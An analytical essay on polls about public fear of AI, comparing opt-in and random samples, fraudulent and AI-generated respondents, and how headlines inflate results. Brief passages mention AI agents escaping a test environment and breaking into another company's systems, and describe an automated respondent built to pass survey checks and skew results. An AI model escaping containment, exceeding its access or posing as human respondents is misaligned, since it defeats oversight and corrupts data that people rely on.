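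The Epoch Times could easily make its next survey more useful by copying a question word for word from a national poll conducted at about the same time, such as Quinnipiac's on whether future AI could threaten human survival. Comparing the two results would show roughly how much the paper's respondents differ from the rest of the country on that question, and give some idea of how to interpret their other answers.

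## Paid online panels and random samples compared

Many national polls on AI rely on volunteers who have signed up to answer surveys for money, though the pollster chooses which of them to invite. AIPI's 84% agreement on the risk of losing control and YouGov's figures on human extinction both came from such volunteers. AP-NORC, Pew, Annenberg and Quinnipiac start with a random sample instead.

### Filling an opt-in sample

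Panel companies recruit members through advertisements on social media and search engines, and through websites that offer rewards for taking surveys. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to other pollsters, Gary Langer (2026) says one company told him it recruited "by invitation", which turned out to include banner advertisements. YouGov has its own panel. Other pollsters buy respondents from marketplaces such as Cint, which combine hundreds of panels. Langer says these marketplaces disclose little about how each panel finds its members.

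The pollster then sets quotas for traits such as age, sex, race and education, and turns people away once their group is full. Software called a router may also decide which survey a person gets. Langer gives the example of a router that sends beer drinkers to a survey about beer, leaving none for the next survey. In the same way, a router could send all the panel's heavy AI users to a chatbot company's study just before a poll on fear of AI, and the pollster would probably never find out.

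Online panels pay respondents very little. One company recommended a minimum of $8 an hour, or 67 cents for a five-minute survey. Because they are paid per survey, people can earn more per hour by clicking through without reading. Pollsters try to catch those who do with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. Langer suggests asking people who claim to skydive to pick their favourite parachute brand from a list that includes one that doesn't exist.

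The last step is weighting the sample. AIPI weighted its June 2026 sample by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and whether respondents had passed the attention checks. YouGov weights by a longer list of variables, including voter registration, voting in 2020 and the party each person identified with around the 2024 election.

### Drawing a random sample

NORC's panel, AmeriSpeak, starts from a list that covers about 97% of the US household population. NORC picks households from it at random and asks them to join, so people can't simply sign up to earn money. For each survey, it draws a random sample of members. AP-NORC (2026) describes a survey from July 23 to 27 that 1,165 people completed, 53 of them by telephone. NORC discarded 83 interviews with people who had skipped at least half the questions, finished in less than a third of the median time or given the same answer to every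 item within every grid.

Interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) call randomly generated numbers rather than drawing on a panel, and they try each number at least three times. On a landline they ask for the adult with the next birthday, because otherwise whoever usually answers the phone would be over-represented. In May 2026, 1,184 of the 1,316 interviews were on mobile phones.

*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll that interviewed 751 people from a voter file by telephone and another 250 online after sending them a text message. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) used a random panel run by the research firm SSRS for its survey on AI. YouGov, whose panel is opt-in, interviewed 2,064 adults about AI in May for CBS News (CBS News/YouGov, 2026). The Future of Life Institute used web panels for its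 *AI Principles* (2026).

The table compares the margins of error that pollsters published with those from the simple formula, which ignores weighting.

| Pollster and date | Source of respondents | Number | Published margin | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center (2026), June 2026 | Random panel | 3,488 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), June–July 2026 | Random panel | 1,320 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
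| AP-NORC, July 2026 | Random panel | 1,165 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, July 2025 | Random panel | 1,005 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, May 2026 | Random telephone numbers | 1,316 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Balara (Fox News), April 2026 | Random draw from voter file | 1,001 | 3 | 3.1 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Opt-in web panels | 1,007 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| FLI, February 2026 | Web panels | 1,004 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

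### Tests against official figures

No official figure exists for fear of AI, so researchers test samples on facts that the government records or measures well. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three random panels and three opt-in samples, with about 5,000 people in each. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, published in 2023, compares the answers with 28 benchmarks on subjects such as health, work, family and voting. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Even the least accurate random panel had a smaller average error (3.0) than the most accurate opt-in sample (5.0).

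For some groups the difference was larger. The opt-in samples were off by an average of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 points for Hispanic adults, while the random panels were off by 3.6 points for both. The random panels were less accurate on turnout in the 2020 election, which all three overestimated by 8 or 9 points. Two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point of the right figure, and the third was 3 points too high. People who agree to join a random panel are apparently more civic-minded than most.

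Pew has an interest in the result, since one of the random panels was its own. It also weighted all six samples using the method it had developed for that panel, and an opt-in company might have done better with its own method. But the other random panels were about as accurate as Pew's. *The Accuracy of Measurements*, an earlier comparison based on surveys from 2012, also found random samples to be the most accurate, even though fewer people were responding to them.

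AIPI's 84% would still be a large majority after an average error of 6 points, but an error of that size could account for the whole 5-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on the same statement. It would matter even more for a claim about what young people think.

### People who agree with everything

Pew traced much of the error to "bogus respondents", who make little or no effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. The share was 15% among people who said they were under 30 and 19% among those who said they were Hispanic. On the random panels, it was 1% or 2% in every group.

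Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, although the true share rounds to zero. Pew suspects that some people lie about their age or ethnicity to pass the screening questions of surveys that are short of young Hispanic people.

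To see how such people change a result, suppose that a share *b* of the sample agrees with everything and that everyone else answers honestly. If the true share is *t*, then

observed share = b + (1 − b) × t

and the error is b × (1 − t). With *b* at 5%, a true 10% becomes 14.5% and a true 80% becomes 81%. The careless respondents add 4.5 points to the rare belief because most of them don't hold it, and about a third of the people who appear to hold it are not answering honestly. They add only 1 point to the common belief because most of them would have agreed anyway.

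| True share who agree | 5% agree with everything | 15% agree with everything | 5% choose at random between agree, disagree and not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 11.2% |
| 80% | 81% | 83% | 77.7% |

People who click at random pull the answers towards equal shares, which makes a large majority look slightly smaller (last column). Careless answers are therefore a poor explanation for AIPI's 84%. Even if 8% of its sample had agreed with everything, the share among the rest would still be about 83%.

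They can explain more surprising results. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* identifies it as a YouGov/Economist poll. The next month, Pew asked its random panel the same question, worded identically, and 3% agreed. By the formula above, the difference would require 17.5% of the young respondents in the first poll to have agreed automatically, close to the 15% in Pew's test.

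The same two polls also differed on abortion. In the opt-in poll, 48% of respondents under 30 said it should always be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% on Pew's panel. If 17.5% of the opt-in respondents had picked one of those answers without reading the question, and the rest had answered like Pew's panel, the opt-in figure would have been only about 37%. So either the opt-in sample had other faults, such as older people posing as young ones, or chance played a part.

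Some findings about AI and extinction deserve the same suspicion, such as YouGov's finding that adults under 30 were more likely than the oldest group to expect the end of the human race within a decade (30% against 13%). If 15% of the younger group had chosen "likely" regardless of the question, the share among the rest would be about 18%, and most of the age gap would disappear. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to look for the same gap in a random sample before reporting that young people are more likely to expect extinction. Annenberg's random panel does show that young adults are more pessimistic about AI in general.

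YouGov has since had to withdraw support for its 2024 finding, in a survey for the Bible Society, that 12% of people attended church at least once a month, up from 8% in 2018, with growth among the young. According to YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, fraudulent respondents changed the key result by a few points because the company had not used some of its anti-fraud measures properly. The survey had quotas for young people from ethnic minorities, and fraud does the most damage in groups where genuine respondents are scarce. Pew Research Center notes that in the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of people aged 18 to 34 who were Christian churchgoers was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. YouGov says that fewer than 1% of its British panellists now fail its fraud tests.

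### Answers generated by AI

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. It kept its answers consistent with an invented age, education and income, and it could follow instructions to push a poll's result in a chosen direction. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person.

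His study shows what is possible, not how often it happens. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried to measure this. They tried out 12 detection tests on 211 people in person and on several AI agents, and kept the five that separated the two best. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. They then surveyed 893 respondents on seven online platforms, with these failure rates:

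- Prolific: 6.0%
- Verasight: 8.6%
- CloudResearch Connect: 10.8%
- Cint Theorem: 11.8%
- Clickworker: 14.3%
- Qualtrics: 19.6%
- Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), reached through CloudResearch: 41.0%

If human respondents fail the test 2.4% of the time and AI agents always fail it, about 4% of Prolific's respondents, 18% of Qualtrics' and 40% of MTurk's were AI. These estimates are rough because each platform supplied only 76 to 205 respondents, so chance alone could move the Qualtrics figure by nearly 8 percentage points either way. Some of those who failed may also have been people who looked up answers or pasted text. Prolific's failure rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person.

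A study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The participants all had high approval ratings from earlier surveys, which probably excluded many cheats. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. According to Langer, Westwood and a co-author put the rate on Prolific at 4.4%, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues' data imply.

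Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing a quality check is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members' devices and past answers. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply. But Zhang and colleagues' results partly support them. The only agent that consistently escaped detection had been built with full knowledge of the tests, and it cost $6.23 per survey to run when the survey paid $1. That would deter someone who wants to make money, but not a government or a campaign that wants to change a result.

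People may still be a bigger problem than bots. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research that traced apparent bots to people in other countries who knew little English and were filling in surveys for money.

Automated responses could also make the public look more relaxed about AI than it is. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests and 1.04 among the rest. On MTurk, removing the failed responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person result. However, this was a single question, and anyone using AI to complete the survey had an obvious interest in calling the practice ethical.

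AIPI describes its sources only as "web panels", so readers can't tell from the rates for named platforms how many of its 1,007 likely voters were real. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the polling profession's main body in the United States. Since June 2026, its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) has required researchers to describe any screening for bots, or to state that they did no quality checks.

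### Why AAPOR objects to the usual margin of error

The *AAPOR Report on Online Panels* called it misleading to give a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample, because volunteers have no known chance of being selected.

AAPOR relaxed its position in 2015 and now lets pollsters publish a measure of precision for an opt-in sample if they explain the statistical model behind it, how they checked the model's assumptions and how they calculated the figure. Otherwise they should say that they used a non-probability method and give no such measure. The main assumption, according to AAPOR (2016), is that weighting has removed any important difference between the sample and the population. Pollsters could check this by comparing their results with known benchmarks, but AAPOR says that few do, with either kind of sample.

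Many opt-in pollsters publish a margin of error with little explanation. AIPI and FLI each state theirs in one short sentence. YouGov lists its weighting variables, then gives a margin of "approximately 3 percentage points". Langer quotes a franker statement from CHIP50, an academic survey project, which calls such calculations "technically inappropriate" for its samples but uses them because it is common practice.

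AIPI and FLI report the largest margins of error in the table above, so they are not overstating their precision by leaving out the effect of weighting, as Fox News seems to do. If FLI's margin is correct, its 1,004 respondents give the same precision as a simple random sample of about 435. But none of these margins accounts for bias. In Pew's test, the formula for a simple random sample gives each sample of 5,000 a margin of 1.4 points, but the average error was about four times that for the opt-in samples and nearly twice that for the random panels.

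### The weaknesses of random samples

Most people selected for a random sample do not take part. In AP-NORC's July survey, 24.9% of the households NORC approached had joined the panel and 29.7% of the panel members invited to the survey completed it, so the overall response rate was 7.4%. Quinnipiac does not give a response rate in its description of the May survey.

Dominitz and Manski (2024) want pollsters to publish a "total margin of error" that covers bias as well as chance, because the usual margin covers only chance. If half of the 7.4% who answer hold a view and nothing is known about everyone else, the true share could be anywhere from 3.7% to 96.3%. Those worst cases would require everyone who didn't answer to hold the same opinion, which nobody believes, and Pew's benchmarks suggest that the real errors are usually a few points. But the reason to expect small errors is testing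 and weighting, which opt-in pollsters also rely on.

Opt-in polls have a good record on elections, where even Pew Research Center accepts that they can perform about as well as traditional polls. A person's last vote is a strong guide to the next one, and pollsters can weight their samples to match the last official result. Soon after each election, they can also check their estimates against the outcome and adjust their methods. Polls on losing control of AI have neither advantage. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, warns that weighting an opt-in sample requires strong assumptions about who takes part. Those assumptions are harder to defend for an opinion that age, education and past vote predict only weakly.

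Pollsters can also combine the two methods. SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* describes using a random sample to train software to recognise bad responses in an opt-in sample.

### The same subjects on both kinds of sample

The best comparison would ask a random sample and an opt-in panel an identically worded question about losing control in the same week. The major AI polls include no such comparison, but some come fairly close on broader questions. The table's figures for job worry count only people with a job. For Annenberg, this means recalculating the published 29% to exclude the 30% of respondents who were not working.

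| Subject | Random sample | Opt-in sample |
|---|---|---|
| Concern or excitement, June 2026 | Pew Research Center: 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally | AIPI: 56% concerned, 18% excited, 19% neutral, 6% not sure |
| AI's impact, February–April 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center: 42% negative, 17% positive, 32% equal, 9% not sure | YouGov (2026): 46% negative, 31% positive, 17% neither, 8% not sure |
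| Regulation, same two surveys | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much, 1% not sure | 75% want more, 9% no change, 4% want less, 11% not sure |
| Worry about losing one's job or hours, same two surveys | 41% worried | 36% concerned, 10% not sure |

The negative answers are similar. AIPI found 4 points more concern than Pew, and YouGov found 4 points more pessimism than Annenberg. Chance could explain either gap. The positive answers differ much more, at 18% against 9% in the first pair and 31% against 17% in the second.

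This difference is more likely to come from the answer options than from people who take online surveys for money being keener on technology. Annenberg let people say that good and bad effects would be equal, which suits anyone with mixed feelings, whereas YouGov's middle option was "neither positive nor negative". The two surveys nearly agree at the extremes, where the middle option matters least: 22% and 24% expected a very negative impact, and 7% and 8% a very positive one. YouGov's paid respondents also didn't use AI more. Twenty-six percent of them said they never used AI tools, while 16% of Annenberg's respondents said they had not used or interacted with AI in the past month.

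The results on jobs are the closest, as is the wording, although YouGov's question also mentioned pay cuts. Excluding people who were not sure, 40% of workers in YouGov's survey and 41% in Annenberg's were worried. In both surveys, 14% of workers were very worried. The gap on regulation is 10 points, more than chance would explain, but a person can think the government has done about the right amount so far and still want more rules as AI improves.

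## How strongly people hold the concern

Even a neutral question put to a perfect sample doesn't show how much people's answers matter to them. One person may agree that AI could escape human control and never think of it again, while another worries about it a great deal but votes on the price of petrol. Most polls on losing control of AI measure only whether people agree that it is a risk, not whether they fear it, rank it above other problems or vote on it. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue, compared with other issues, its salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public over AI risk, links an issue's weight in policymaking to its salience.

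### Concern and daily worry

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that respondents who said they were concerned might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked American adults that month how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more.

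That question covered every kind of harm, so daily worry about extinction alone can't have been more common. In a separate question, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

Rethink Priorities had no figures on how much people worry about other things. If 72% would also say they rarely worry about nuclear war, the AI result may have more to do with how rarely people worry about such risks in daily life than with their views on AI. In the survey, expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than expecting extinction did. This may be because people can picture losing a job and think about how they would cope, whereas extinction is abstract even to those who expect it.

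In December 2025, Fox News found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up from 56% two years earlier. That rise is better evidence of change than the gap between Fox's figures and those of Rethink Priorities, which found in spring 2023 that 28% of people worried at least a fair amount. Fox's figure was already twice that by late 2023, so most of the gap must come from differences between the surveys, most likely that Rethink Priorities asked about daily life. In a YouGov survey from spring 2026, in which people could choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

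The gap between expecting something and worrying about it appears for job losses as well as extinction. Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, a Gallup report (Saad, 2026), found that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier.

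### Answers made up on the spot

Some people who answer a survey question had no opinion on it before they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse drew attention to this in the 1960s, using a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them changed sides between interviews, seemingly at random. Converse concluded that they had no real view and had made up an answer on the spot, and he called such answers "non-attitudes". Rethink Priorities warns that AI polls may likewise record "pseudo-opinions", because the subject is complicated and new to most respondents.

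An invented example shows why a single poll can't reveal how many respondents are guessing. Suppose 30% of a sample have never thought about whether AI will cause human extinction, and they guess, half answering "likely" and half "unlikely". If the "likely" total is 27%, 15 of those points come from guessers and only 12 from people with a real opinion. A second poll would probably give 27% again, since about as many guessers would switch in one direction as in the other. A pollster would have to question the same people again to notice that more than a quarter of those who had said "likely" now said "unlikely".

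Still, an improvised answer can reflect a stable attitude. A person who has never considered human extinction may answer "likely" because of a lasting distrust of technology companies.

### The Argument's poll of voters

In a survey by the magazine The Argument around the start of June 2026, 27% of registered voters said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. In all, 25% said extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top-two issue. The magazine's headline was "25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care".

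The data don't show that voters "don't care". Voters could name only two issues, so someone who ranked AI third, after the cost of living and health care, would be counted as not caring. "Could" is also weaker than "likely", so the share of voters who think AI *could* end humanity is probably well above 27%.

Only about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat wider or narrower, but expecting extinction made little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a top issue. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly did not expect extinction, so they must have had other reasons.

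This could reflect indifference, or a belief that the danger is far off. In Rethink Priorities' survey, more than twice as many people thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10. A voter who thinks extinction is decades away might reasonably give more weight to immediate concerns, such as rent, when voting in the next congressional election.

People may not fully believe their own answers. If respondents had no real opinion and answered at random, their answers to different questions would be unrelated, which would produce the pattern in The Argument's data. However, Rethink Priorities found no sign that people exaggerate their fear. It asked respondents to guess what share of the population would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people who misstate their own view to make a good impression will be more honest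 about other people's. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who held that view themselves. If anything, people were understating their fear, though they may just be bad at guessing what others think.

Others may feel that nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, mentioned the killer robots in *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Voting may not seem likely to help either. The Pulse of NH reported that in the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 49% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% trusted the Democrats more and 19% the Republicans. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would do better, 51% named the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, so some people who trust neither party will presumably still pick one if pressed.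 A frightened voter who thinks no candidate would reduce the danger has good reason to vote on other issues.

The Argument's analysts prefer another explanation, that the concern is dormant. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. Jain compared the issue to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. The Argument also points out that voters in its poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

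### Salience after September 2026

Events in the following months partly tested this explanation. Voters in The Argument's poll answered before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and Anthropic's staff issued their warnings. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of adults had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since March. That was up from 36% in August, but with 1,277 respondents, chance alone could explain the 3-point rise.

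By October, AI was a middling election issue. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November midterms. That put it eleventh of 16 issues, far behind the economy (84%) but close to gun policy (45%) and abortion (46%). Pew's respondents could call any number of issues very important, so the 44% is not evidence of a surge since The Argument's 6%.

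The parties differ more over how important AI is than over whether it will destroy humanity. In Politico's September poll, the left and the right were equally likely to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates told Pew Research Center that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. For Democratic voters, AI was about as important as immigration. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide in September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

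Pew's 44% cannot be read as the share of people who vote on loss of control, because "artificial intelligence" on a list of issues also covers jobs, schools and electricity bills. A voter could also call AI very important because of a data centre being built nearby. When Pew asked about political leaders who support building data centres nearby, 61% of voters said they disliked such leaders and 8% said they liked them. Even among Republican voters, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them.

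In early exit polls published by CBS News (2026), voters picking their most important issue from a list chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy. Allowing voters only one answer gives little information about issues they consider less important. The percentages are much larger when people can rate each issue separately. In the same exit polls, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor in their vote.

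So the September warnings did not turn AI into a leading election issue. This doesn't refute Jain, because he was talking about harm that people can see, and the escaped agents harmed companies and agencies rather than most voters' daily lives. His comparison with abortion also suggests that concern can fade after it has risen, since Pew Research Center found that abortion was considerably less central to Democratic voters in 2026 than in 2022.

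### What people would give up for safety

Another way to gauge the strength of a concern is to ask what people would sacrifice for it. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, 2026. Most worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried about misuse. Yet very few wanted to stop AI development completely, and the preferred option was to slow it down. Most thought that the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China, and many hoped for medical and scientific discoveries.

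People can favour both slowing AI development and staying ahead of China when pollsters ask about them separately, but the two are hard to combine unless China slows down too. When respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had to choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The Straits Times also reports that 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

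These margins are large, but the choice was easy. Respondents could pick safety without accepting that the country would fall behind, and they were not asked to give up anything else for it.

Support for new data centres drops when people are told they would pay more for energy. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Politico poll from early 2026 in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Support for AI safety rules might fall less, because people who want protection from a disaster may expect to pay for it. A poll could test this by asking whether people would still want the rules if they added $5 a month to the price of software, or delayed a new cancer drug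 by a year.

### Loss of control beside jobs, electricity and misinformation

CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about its other effects, while age and party matter much less. Jobs rank high in most surveys that compare worries about AI, but the order depends on which worries the pollster lists. The table combines the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, which asked about five risks in the same way, with three surveys on narrower questions, including AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), on how people judge information.

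| Worry | What the pollster measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | High risk that AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | The Pulse of NH |
| Jobs | High risk that AI eliminates many jobs | 65% | The Pulse of NH |
| Dependence | High risk that people can't make their own decisions without AI | 62% | The Pulse of NH |
| Inequality | High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 54% | The Pulse of NH |
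| Extinction | High risk that AI causes human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Own job | Worry that technology could make it obsolete (workers only) | 27% | Saad |
| Electricity and water | AI's impact on household utility costs over 10 years | 38% negative, 14% positive, 22% equal, 26% not sure | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Misinformation | AI will make it harder to correct false information | 35% | AP-NORC |

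The ABC poll has no item on loss of control. The closest item is hacking, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, but respondents could equally have pictured a criminal using AI. People rate human control and jobs about equally when they rate each concern separately, as in AP-NORC's September survey, but more choose the economy when they have to pick between concerns, as the Foundation for American Innovation found.

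Draeger reports that higher electricity costs were the most common top concern in a Politico poll from early 2026, named by 29% of respondents, compared with 24% for blackouts and 21% for job loss. But the concern may not be very firm, since a quarter of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's respondents that spring did not know how AI would affect their bills. Voters surveyed by the Foundation for American Innovation worried most about whether they could trust and rely on AI models, with job displacement just behind.

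Opinion is more mixed on misinformation than on jobs. AP-NORC found that only 20% of adults think it is easy to check whether AI-generated information is accurate, but 46% expect AI to make complicated information easier to understand.

The three polls that compared several worries each found a different one in first place: hacking, electricity costs and unreliability. Extinction came last in the only poll known to have included it. But that ranking reflects how many people see a high risk, not how bad each outcome would be. The end of the human race, which 33% saw as a high risk, is not obviously a smaller worry than the loss of many jobs, which 65% saw as one.

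### Whether fear of extinction displaces other worries

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British.

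Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be.

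The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, statistically uncertain amount in the third.

One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of them would pass the usual significance test by chance. They corrected for the number of tests, and the result then narrowly missed the threshold. The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise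 of 0.11 points that could easily be due to chance. Its published figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, so the drop in the second experiment was probably a fluke or an overestimate.

Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Many may have scored every harm near the top of the scale, which would leave little room to rate a catastrophe higher. Or they may not have been picturing the end of humanity, in which case the phrase "human extinction" in a poll may also mean less to respondents than to the people who quote the poll.

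The experiments show that people can worry more about one danger of AI without worrying less about others. But a rating scale lets people raise one score without lowering another, while a newspaper's front page and a legislature's calendar have limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts the result as evidence that concern about one risk does not distract individuals from others. It leaves open how institutions are affected, including which risks get funding and regulators' attention.

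## How campaigns turn survey results into political claims

Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so lawmakers who judge public opinion by the letters they receive may not realise that most constituents are worried about it. Campaign groups commission polls partly to make that worry visible. But the results of a long questionnaire have to be reduced to one sentence before a minister or senator can use them. The sponsor chooses the questions and the headline, reporters choose the findings they consider newsworthy, and a campaigner or aide adapts what remains for a letter, speech or advert.

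### What drops out on the way

The sponsor first chooses what to ask. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress had a polling firm ask 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question gave two examples, developing weapons of mass destruction and blackmailing users, so the 63% may combine worry about misuse with worry about AI acting on its own.

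Sponsors also choose whom to ask. In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters about AI for a poll of House districts, and it also polled states with close Senate races. Its *New Polling* (2026) reports that 55% of voters in the Senate states were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its growth. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a lobbying group, concluded in the same release that "we need AI legislation now". Polling battleground voters makes sense for a group that wants the attention of politicians who might lose their seats, but these voters' answers don't describe the whole country. Voters can also be more concerned than excited without wanting a new law, so a pollster has to ask about that separately.

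Headlines can overstate survey results. The Quinnipiac University Poll announced in a September 2026 headline that 73% of respondents were "concerned" about a potential threat to human survival. Two days later, International Business Times ran the headline *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), which counted the 35% who were only "somewhat concerned" as fearful. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, had pointed out that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others, but neither headline included that finding.

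A survey release timed to an event gets more coverage, but the event can also affect the answers. Public First began interviewing for a Politico survey the day after Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. Readers in September 2026 knew what was in the news that week, but someone who finds the percentage in a campaign leaflet a year later probably won't know, and may mistake a reaction to the news for a settled opinion.

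### How "moderate risk" became "terrified"

Politico's poll went through most of these stages in about three days. Respondents rated the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the three strongest answers, and *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, from the Polish news site Interia, adds the two weakest, a very small risk (15%) and none (7%). The remaining 15% gave no answer. "Moderate" was therefore the middle option of five, which people without a firm view often choose.

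Depending on where a writer stops adding, the same answers support four different percentages.

| Answers counted | Total | What the total means |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% | The risk is at least significant |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | The risk is at least moderate |
| Every answer except "no risk" and no answer | 78% | There is some risk, however small |

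Politico used the third total, writing that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". But people who see a very small risk also think that AI could destroy humanity, so the 78% figure fits that sentence better. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, used 78%. Its headline was that most Americans think the risk is real, which is an odd way to describe a group that includes people who consider it very small.

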